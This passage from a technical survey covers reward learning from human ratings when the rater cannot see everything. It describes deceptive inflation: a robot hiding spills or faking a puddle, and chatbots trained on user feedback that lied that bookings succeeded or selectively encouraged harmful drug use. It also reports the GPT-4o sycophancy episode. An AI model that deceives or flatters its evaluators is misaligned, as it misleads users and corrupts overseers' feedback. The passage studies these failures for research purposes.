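Suppose this learner has the coffee job and knows what deliveries and steps are worth to her, but not whether she minds spills. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that she does. Covering a spill takes one more step than leaving it, so covering is worse whether or not she minds spills. The learner gives no weight to the high rating that covering would bring.

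Cohen goes further and conjectures that the learner would try to keep her informed. His reason is that her ratings reveal more about her utility when her observations tell her more about the state. In the coffee example, the argument works like this:

- If the robot hurries and leaves the spill visible, she rates the trip 0 if she minds spills and 8 if she doesn't. One rating settles the question.
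- If it covers the spill, she will usually picture a dry floor and report 7 whether or not she minds spills. A rating of 7 lowers the robot's belief that she minds only from 0.60 to 0.57.
- Leaving one spill visible costs the robot 0.8 in expected utility compared with a careful trip (3.2 instead of 4). Once it knows what she thinks of spills, every later trip is worth 5.6 on average instead of 4.

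So the robot has a reason to let her see a spill, because her reaction is useful to it.

The argument has a gap, because the robot can learn from her rating as long as it knows what she believes, even if what she believes is false. Suppose it could walk carefully and put down a plastic puddle that she would take for spilled coffee. It would learn as much from her rating as it would if the spill were real, and the trip would still be worth 4. The robot would then have a reason to trick her, unless she also minded being tricked. It also loses its reason to inform her once it is sure of her utility function, because it then gains nothing from her ratings.

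### Evaluators who don't follow the script

Cohen concedes that people won't produce ratings this way, since they would have to write down their utility function and sample from their own beliefs. The learner assumes that they do. This is the usual problem of misspecification, and the rule's complexity may make it worse. If someone rates a covered spill 6 because she is in a good mood, the learner has to attribute the 6 to some combination of beliefs and values.

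Another objection is that even a perfectly rational evaluator who understood how the learner works could often do better by not following the rule. Suppose the robot estimates that it spills on only one hurried trip in ten, while she knows it spills every time. If she honestly reports that a spill is as bad as 8 extra steps, the robot values a hurried trip at $8 - 0.8 = 7.2$ and keeps hurrying. To make it walk carefully, she has to act as though a spill were worse than 40 extra steps. The robot would then walk 40 extra steps to avoid a spill that she minds only as much as 8.

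The robot's policy is the best one if the evaluator rates by the rule, but given that policy, she could do better by rating differently. Honest rating may still be wise, because exaggerating helps only if she is right that the robot is mistaken, and her exaggeration stays in the robot's estimate after the robot has corrected the mistake.

An older method, *inverse reward design*, also treats the rewards a person supplies as evidence about what she wants. A designer writes a complete reward function with certain surroundings in mind, and the learner assumes only that the function leads to good behaviour in those surroundings. If she was thinking of indoor floors and wrote nothing about ice, the learner doesn't conclude that ice is harmless. Cohen's learner would behave much like this one if it were certain that the evaluator believed she was in the surroundings the designer had in mind. Cohen's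 learner also considers every other belief she might have, which makes it more general and much harder to build. Nobody can calculate with all computable worlds and priors, so the design is useful for studying incentives but isn't a practical algorithm.

### Looking better and proving it at a cost

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied an ordinary learner, which assumes the evaluator saw everything, in cases where she saw only part. In their model, she compares two stretches of behaviour and tends to choose the one she believes has the higher return. She averages over all the histories she considers possible, weighted by her beliefs, whereas Cohen's evaluator reports the value of one history drawn from her beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same behaviour always looks the same to her, the learner ends up maximising how good its behaviour looks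 to her.

To describe the ways this can go wrong, they define two errors. The *overestimation error* $E^+$ is how much the believed return exceeds the true return, and zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* $E^-$ is how much it falls short. Both are averages over the behaviour a policy produces. They then compare the learned policy with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the learned policy has a larger overestimation error and also looks better to her.
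- *Overjustification* means that the learned policy has a smaller underestimation error but a lower true return. The learner pays too much to make a good impression.

The robot that lays the mat meets the definition of deceptive inflation. Its overestimation error is $6.2 - (-1) = 7.2$, compared with zero for careful walking. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, explained why the definition has two conditions in the AXRP podcast episode *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). The researchers adopted an account of deception as causing a false belief in pursuit of something other than the truth. Here the false belief is the evaluator's overestimate of the return, and the learner benefits by looking better.

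Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning the next one. Reporting for the full hour would give the advisor a more accurate picture of the work but leave no time for planning.

They prove that if the learned policy isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to her, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average return she believes it has. Then

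$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

The one exception is an evaluator who knows the learner's exact policy and how the world responds to it. Such an evaluator would estimate the policy's average return correctly without watching the learner, but real people don't have that knowledge.

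### When the learner knows what she believes

If the algorithm's mistake is assuming that the evaluator saw everything, the obvious remedy is to include her beliefs in the rating rule. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator who judges an assistant's work by reading a log.

In one task, the assistant has to install software for a graphics card. It can skip part of the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped that part or hid a failure. In the other task, the assistant has to install NumPy, a Python library whose normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. It can skip NumPy, install it normally, or install it and produce a long log that proves success but that the evaluator would prefer not to read.

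| Task | Her reading of an empty log | Learner that assumes she sees everything | Learner that knows her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics software | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Graphics software that rarely installs | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Attempts it openly | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy | 90% chance that it installed | Skips it | Installs it normally (best) |
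| NumPy | 10% chance that it installed | Produces the long log | Installs it normally (best) |

The NumPy rows show that she can't solve the problem by being more suspicious or more trusting. A normal installation leaves an empty log if it succeeds and an error message if it fails, while skipping always leaves an empty log. If an error looks worse to her than an empty log, skipping looks better than a normal installation. The ordinary learner therefore skips NumPy if she is trusting and produces the long log if she is not.

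Knowing the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, although the researchers attributed the result for software that rarely installs to luck. It didn't help in the first case, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed errors. Her choices therefore reveal how much she values these two outcomes on average, but not how much she values each.

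The coffee robot can have the same difficulty. Suppose it knows that a mat means a 10% chance of a spill to her. Her ratings of trips with mats tell it only that

$$0.9\,G(\text{mat, dry floor}) + 0.1\,G(\text{mat, spill}) = 6.2.$$

The true values of 7 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 5.8 and 9.8, which would make a covered spill the best outcome. No number of ratings of mats can rule out the second pair. The robot needs a further assumption, such as that a spill is equally bad whether or not a mat covers it. Then a single rating of a visible spill is enough to recover the true values.

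Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. They show that some return functions that fit all her choices can lead to worse behaviour than maximising how good things look. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But this still requires a nearly correct description of what a person believes after every possible observation, and nobody has one for a complicated task. Whether a learner could infer those beliefs together with the goal is part of the wider problem of separating the goal from the rating rule.

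### Beliefs about a few features

People don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that might lie behind a log file. They are more likely to think "it works, but it's messy". Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, which are the high-level properties that the evaluator cares about. Behaviour $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and after observing $o$ she believes the strengths are $\epsilon(o)$. If $R$ contains the value she places on each feature, then

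$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad \hat G(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot R.$$

The same $R$ appears in both equations, so the learner can use the evaluator's ratings and its knowledge of $\epsilon$ to work out $R$, then use $\lambda$ to calculate what she would think of any behaviour if she understood it correctly.

In their example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The numbers in the middle columns are the strengths of each feature:

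| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

This gives four equations with four unknowns. The only solution is that Alice values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear plots at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. The learner can now score any story with known features. If Alice's values for scariness and moral lessons were known in advance to be exact opposites, the learner would not need the third story.

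In a second example, a person rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security vulnerability. Since she wrongly believes that none of them has one, her ratings would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or loved them. A learner could fit her ratings perfectly and still conclude that vulnerabilities are good. If she also rates a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she does notice, the learner can tell which is true. This works even if she still misses the first vulnerability, as long as the learner knows that she missed it.

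So the evaluator can be wrong about some things, as long as her beliefs vary enough across everything she rates to reveal what she thinks of each feature. This is much easier to meet than perfect observation, but it requires more of the learner, which must represent both the vulnerabilities she overlooks and the fact that she overlooks them.

Lang and Forré then ask whether the learner needs exactly the right model of her beliefs. They prove that an inexact one is good enough if it meets two conditions:

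- It *covers* the true model. For every set of values she might have, the inexact model can produce both the true returns and the ratings she would give.
- It is *complete*, which means that her ratings leave no ambiguity about the return.

Suppose Alice cares about four features, but the learner describes stories with ten. Its model covers hers if each of her features is a weighted sum of the ten, and the same weights apply to what a story contains and to what she believes it contains. The learner doesn't need to identify her four features, but it may need ten suitably different stories to determine ten values, where four would have been enough. A richer model is more likely to cover the true one, but it is harder to make complete.

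They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, because other researchers have found that people can interpret weighted sums of these. They ran no experiments, and their main results assume that the evaluator can put an exact number on everything she sees. The theory still gives designers a useful target, because a model that covers a person's beliefs is a more realistic goal than one that matches them.

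### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

People who use a chatbot often can't see what it did on their behalf or check what it told them, yet developers train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of training, with language models playing the users and giving the ratings. The chatbot, usually a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, talked with these simulated users and learned from their ratings over several rounds.

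In one scenario, the user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling, for example by asking whether she wanted to go to New York in this weather. Both behaviours are forms of deceptive inflation. When the researchers used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but discouraged users more, which is harder to notice.

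In another scenario, users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some reward it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving the others sensible advice. This held when these users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

These scenarios call for different remedies. The travel customer has a false belief about what the chatbot did, and a learner with a correct model of her beliefs could discount her praise. The therapy user has read the whole reply, but the reply she praises is bad for her. The learner would need to model her rating as based on what she wants now, not on what she would want on reflection.

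The simulations are strong evidence that chatbots will learn through training to find and exploit such weaknesses if they exist. They provide little evidence of how common the weaknesses are, because the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. The 2% result partly answers this objection, because even rare weaknesses could matter. It also makes the behaviour hard to detect. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour.

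### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

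The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users seemed to like the update, so the company released it, even though some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no test for flattery. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will score better on a test based on their ratings.

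OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change the ratings caused. The company altered several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up data. It called its explanation an early assessment.

### Measuring the taste for agreement

Researchers published more systematic measurements in 2026. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons between chatbot replies. They used an AI grader, which agreed with human judges about 92% of the time, to score how far each reply agreed with the user. The table shows how often the reply that people preferred was the more agreeable one:

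| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference when the user makes a false moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

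Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and part of it is reasonable because many users' claims are true. The last column is more worrying for anyone who trains on users' ratings, because the real users on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most strongly in a category where it was wrong. The collections differ in their questions as well as their raters, so the raters may not account for the whole gap.

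People may prefer replies that agree with their false beliefs even if they don't want flattery. Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds and gives a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees. She may like to hear that she is right, or she may want accurate information and think she has just received it. She is about equally likely to give this rating in either case, so a learning algorithm can't infer her goal from the rating alone. If the algorithm assumes she knows the truth, it will infer that she prefers the falsehood.

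Even a weak preference can have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases agreement with false claims when replies that agree tend to earn more reward than replies that correct the user. In the simplest case, where agreeing always earns $g$ more than correcting, a model that originally agreed with probability $p$ will agree with probability

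$$\frac{p\,e^{\eta g}}{p\,e^{\eta g} + 1 - p}$$

after training. Here $\eta$ is how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original model. If ties are left out, the paid workers in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, which corresponds to $g = 0.35$ under the usual logistic rule. Suppose a model agrees with false claims half the time before training. With $\eta = 1$ it would then agree 59% of the time, and with $\eta = 10$ it would agree 97% of the time. This calculation leaves out any reward for accuracy, which could cancel the effect.

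How often a model agrees with false claims after training on preferences also depends on how often it did so before. At $\eta = 10$, a model that started by agreeing with them once in a thousand times would end up doing so only about 3% of the time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that real models start much higher. It tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Before training on preferences, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterwards. Training on preferences raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

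This is good evidence that human judgements didn't cause most of the flattery in those models. It is weaker evidence about cases like GPT-4o, because those models were small and learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, not from their own users' thumbs-up ratings.

Information about a user also affects how much a model flatters her. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before her question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Placing a conversation with a different person there also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. The models received no further training in this experiment, so interpreting ratings better would not by itself remove the effect.

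## When the goal and the rating rule cannot be told apart

A user may give a false reply a thumbs-up because they want flattery, or because they want the truth and mistakenly believe the reply is true. Ratings depend on both the goal and the rating rule, and different combinations of the two can produce the same ratings.

Suppose the robot at the fork doesn't know which room the evaluator wants, and also doesn't know whether she tends to praise short trips or long ones. If she judges by return, with some random error, she says "good" with these probabilities:

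| Corridor | Wants the kitchen, tends to praise trips of less than five steps | Wants the laboratory, tends to praise trips of more than three steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.27 |

No number of ratings can distinguish these two evaluators, even though the robot should take A for one and C for the other. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the two rooms are equally likely to be the goal and is 90% sure that the evaluator praises short trips. Ratings that match this table will raise its belief in the kitchen to 0.9 but no higher. That 0.9 is the robot's initial confidence about her rule, which these ratings cannot change.

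Few people praise failure on purpose, but the same problem arises when an evaluator overlooks every security vulnerability in the code she rates. The learner cannot tell from her ratings alone whether she doesn't care about security or doesn't notice the vulnerabilities.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem for a learner that watches a person act. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. They suppose that the learner already knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly, so it only has to find a planner and a reward function that fit:

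$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Every reward function fits the evidence, because there is a planner that outputs the policy $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The learner therefore can't rule out any reward function. A result by Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever the learner then does, its regret under at least one of these functions is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. They then describe three absurd people who all behave exactly like the real one:

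- One wants nothing and simply follows $\pi$.
- One gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- One gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Any planner and reward function that fit $\pi$ can be used to generate it, so a program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each absurd explanation is only a few lines longer than that program.

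Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the exact opposite of a sensible one. If the planner $p$ and reward function $R$ fit the data, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying $p$. The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the program's length.

The proof assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the absurd explanations only tie with the sensible one, but the learner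 still can't choose between them.

In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confident manner that his cards are better. You could watch how she plays when she knows his cards, but you can learn from that only if you assume she plays sensibly then.

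*Normative assumptions* are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### From actions to ratings

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour. Much of it seems to extend to ratings, but this is an argument, not a published theorem.

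For ratings, the policy becomes a complete table of how likely the evaluator is to give each rating to each piece of behaviour, and the planner becomes her rating rule. Any goal then fits the table, because for every goal there is a rule that would lead her to give these ratings. Reversing both her goal and her rule, for example, leaves the ratings unchanged. The result about regret depends only on how little the learner knows about the goal, so it also holds when the evidence is ratings.

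Preferring simple explanations doesn't help here either, because it gives a learner no reason to reject the very simple explanation that the evaluator's reward function is identical to her ratings. A learner assumes this when it treats ratings as rewards to collect, and the same assumption sends a dog round in circles.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that sensible explanations are long is weaker for ratings, because they were considering everything a person does. Rating is a narrow task, and a sensible explanation of it can be short, such as "she wants the kitchen and usually praises short trips." But the absurd explanations can reuse that description, so the sensible one is at best as short as they are.

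One advantage of ratings over observed behaviour is that a designer can tell the evaluator what "good" should mean. The learner must then assume that she understood and followed the instruction. If it knows her rating rule exactly, it can sometimes recover what it needs, as Knox and colleagues proved for comparisons judged by regret. In practice, the rule it assumes will always be at least slightly wrong.

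### What a slightly wrong rule costs

Suppose the last part of corridor B is a little harder on the way to the laboratory, so B's return is −4.2 if the goal is the laboratory and −4 if it is the kitchen. The robot assumes that the evaluator's border for "good" is −5, so it expects her to praise B 73% of the time if she wants the kitchen and 69% if she wants the laboratory. She wants the kitchen, but her border is −4.75, slightly stricter than the robot assumes, so she praises B 68% of the time.

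That is closer to what the robot expects from someone who wants the laboratory. If it keeps taking B, it will typically be 99% sure of the wrong room after about 700 ratings. An error of five percentage points in the rule has reversed the robot's conclusion about her goal, because the expected ratings for B are almost the same under both goals. For A, the expected rates of praise are 95% and 27%, so her extra strictness would do no harm there.

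Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study small modeling errors in learning from demonstrations. Their learner assumes a model of how a person chooses actions, then picks the reward parameters that make the person's observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

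For any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there can be a person who differs from the model by as little as you like but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value. The construction makes the person more likely to take actions in tiny intervals around the ones she demonstrated. She hardly differs from the model overall, but all the learner's data comes from those intervals.

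Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they prove that the error stays bounded under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action can't become less likely and then more likely again. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, and $D$ for the average divergence between the person and the model, then

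$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $c$ is larger when the condition holds more strongly. Halving the model's error then halves the bound on the squared error in the goal. The condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example on nine tiles in which going up is the best move when a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

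Their experiments were more encouraging. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. People often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and mixed increasing proportions of it into the learner's model of them. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model became more accurate.

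This is good evidence that small errors in a model aren't always disastrous. But the learner had to infer only one number, and mixing in the real policy corrects the model everywhere at once. By contrast, a researcher who improves a model by hand might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out.

### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also studied demonstrations, but gave the learner unlimited data. A learner that assumes people always act optimally needs that assumption to be exactly right. One that assumes people take better actions exponentially more often (*Boltzmann rationality*) can be wrong by a lot, as long as it only needs to find the best policy. It then works if the person takes every action sometimes and, in every state, takes the best action more often than any other.

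Suppose the evaluator walks to the kitchen herself, taking route A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that A is best. But it also infers that C is better than B, so if A is blocked, it will take C, the slowest route. For the learner to rank every policy correctly, its model of her can be wrong only about how random her choices are.

Both kinds of learner can infer a badly wrong reward function if they assume the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order. If either assumption is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the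 true one, which they describe as very large.

The discount factor matters so much because large rewards at different times can almost cancel. For example, an action might bring a reward of 900 now and a reward of −1,000 one step later. Its total value is zero with a discount factor of 0.90 and −10 with a discount factor of 0.91. If both rewards were a hundred times larger, the same change in the discount factor would lower the total from zero to −1,000.

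Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the goal. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing any decision. A very small reward function and its negative have similar parameters but lead to opposite behaviour.

Hong and colleagues' bound for a wrong discount factor guarantees very little when people look far ahead. For discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 and five possible actions, it allows a divergence of up to 167 times the largest reward. Skalse and Abate, however, describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, and they accept that a learner might avoid the worst cases by considering fewer reward functions. For example, if only one event in a task earns a reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policy is best.

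More recent papers, also about demonstrations, show how much depends on what the learner assumes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses the environments where an expert demonstrates a task. If the expert behaves as their model assumes, the learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds. If she doesn't, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to how suboptimal she is. That term comes from the expert's mistakes, so there is little reason to expect more demonstrations to remove it.

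People may also still be learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who assumes only that a person's average regret per step approaches zero over time. The observer can learn to act well, but has no guarantee of learning how much better one action is than another. An observer who assumes that the person's choices approach Boltzmann rationality can estimate those differences too, but this stronger assumption can be wrong in more ways.

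None of these papers studied ratings. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which SABL usually failed when its assumption about the evaluator's silence was the opposite of the truth, but those simulations tested only a large error in the rule.

### Assuming that she is right more often than wrong

If a learner assumes that an evaluator is right more often than wrong, it can rule out the possibility that she praises failure. This assumption is normative, because no set of ratings can confirm it. I-SABL depends on this assumption when it uses praise and punishment to interpret silence.

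The robot can infer the right room without knowing exactly how often she is right. Suppose she wants the kitchen and marks corridors right or wrong, and the robot takes A ten times. It assumes that she makes a mistake 10% of the time, so each "good" multiplies the odds of the kitchen by 9 and each "bad" divides them by 9. If she actually makes a mistake 30% of the time, she will typically give seven "good" ratings and three "bad" ones. The odds of the kitchen rise to $9^4$, or about 6,600 to 1, so the robot is far too confident but still favors the right room. If she made a mistake 60% of the time, the same calculation would give odds of 81 to 1 for the laboratory, which is the wrong room.

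This resembles Skalse and Abate's result that a learner can find the best policy if people take the best action most often. In both cases, the assumption has to hold wherever the learner needs an answer, not just on average. An evaluator could judge 95% of coffee deliveries correctly and still misjudge almost every spill under a mat.

### Calibrating on a task with a known goal

Researchers can also test which rule an evaluator uses by giving her a goal. Suppose they pay her according to how quickly the robot reaches the kitchen, and the robot takes A. She says "good" with probability 0.95 if she praises short trips and 0.27 if she praises long ones. Three "good" ratings therefore favour the ordinary rule by 44 to 1.

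In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues used this approach to interpret facial reactions, which are ambiguous because a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration.

Seventeen people each watched three rounds of a game in which a taxi drove around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told participants that their pay would depend on the taxi's earnings and that their reactions were being recorded for research, but didn't ask them to teach the taxi. A neural network then learned to predict the taxi's rewards from participants' head movements and facial muscles. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could also use it on other tasks.

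Before training the network, six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward themselves. They watched the recordings of faces beside a version of the game that hid what each object was. Their average score was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing. Five did better than guessing, but only one did so significantly, with a score of 0.57. Faces therefore contain some information about rewards, but people find it hard to extract.

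The trained network could use recorded faces to rank the game's events by reward, and live reactions helped a learner improve its driving. The researchers also used the network to rank a robot's attempts at sorting cans for recycling, which 14 of the same people had watched. They describe this as a proof of concept.

Calibration solves the problem of opposite explanations only for the task where researchers know the goal. The sorting test is some evidence that people react the same way to a new task, but their pay depended on the robot's success in that task too. An owner watching a robot in her kitchen might react less strongly, or to different things. Training people to judge in a particular way, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, has a similar limit.

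### Combining ratings with other evidence

If her ratings leave the robot undecided between two explanations, it can look at what else she does. Jeon and colleagues developed a general way to do this called *reward-rational choice*. It treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The learner translates every option $c$ into a stretch of behaviour $\psi(c)$, and assumes that people tend to choose the option with the highest reward:

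$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}.$$

Their formula for a +1 rating is one case. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write out several others:

| What she does | Options the learner assumes she had |
|---|---|
| Says "good" | The behaviour she saw, or the behaviour she expected |
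| Compares two clips | One clip or the other |
| Corrects the robot | Her corrected route, or the robot's own |
| Switches the robot off | Staying still from then on, or continuing |

The learner multiplies the probabilities from all the feedback it has received. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the evaluator wants the kitchen and praises short trips, or wants the laboratory and praises long ones. If she then moves the robot from C to A, this formula with $\beta = 1$ makes the kitchen 55 times as likely as the laboratory. The robot can also conclude that she praises short trips.

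That conclusion assumes that her corrections are more reliable than her ratings, or at least that the two don't contain the same mistakes. If she wrongly believes that C is the short way to the kitchen, she will praise C and also steer the robot into it, and all the evidence will suggest that her goal is the laboratory.

The learner also has to know which options she had in mind. Suppose she moves the robot into B because she knows A is locked. A robot that thinks she could have chosen A may conclude that she wants it in the storeroom. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), and Skalse and Abate report that the consequences can be catastrophic.

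Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward function more than other kinds of feedback when the learner could receive only five pieces, but comparisons narrowed it down most when feedback was unlimited. They didn't study ratings. They also proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some reward functions indistinguishable, and they recommend teaching in several environments. This helps with ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however many environments the learner observes.

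### Noticing that nothing fits

Bayes' rule compares the candidate goals with one another, so it can't reveal that all of them are wrong. Suppose the robot considers only the kitchen and the laboratory, and assumes the ordinary return-based rule. It takes A five times and C five times, and the evaluator says "bad" every time. These ratings are equally unlikely under both goals, so the robot's belief stays at 0.5. But someone who wanted either room would give these ratings only about once in 20 million times. The robot can detect the problem if it checks that probability as well as comparing the goals.

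It still wouldn't know what was wrong. She might want the storeroom, which B reaches fastest, or she might want the kitchen and be so strict that she calls almost everything "bad". Asking her to compare A with B would help, because she should prefer B in the first case and A in the second.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe earlier methods in which a robot checks how well its candidate goals explain a person's input and flags any input those goals can't explain. Their own method looks for aspects of a task that someone taught poorly. For example, a person who demonstrates how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about people nearby. The robot finds this gap from her demonstrations, then asks her to compare movements that differ in how close they come to people and tells her what to focus on.

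In simulations with few questions, starting from this diagnosis outperformed a standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward. These results come from demonstrations and comparisons, but a robot that learns from ratings could use the same idea to decide what to ask next.

A learning algorithm that allows for every possible rating rule can explain any ratings, so it can never detect a poor fit. Assuming a narrow rule makes a poor fit easier to detect, but it also causes false alarms when an evaluator is merely unusual.

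Even a narrow rule can fit well and still lead to the wrong goal. The slightly strict evaluator praised B 68% of the time, and the robot expected 69% from someone who wanted the laboratory, so a check for poor fit would not detect the mistake. The robot would discover it only by trying A or C, or by asking her a different kind of question.

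## Acting on an uncertain estimate of the goal

A learner usually has to act while its estimate of the evaluator's goal is still uncertain. Suppose the robot at the fork assigns a probability of 0.6 to the kitchen and 0.4 to the laboratory. It can act on the more likely goal alone or take both into account.

### One goal or the whole distribution

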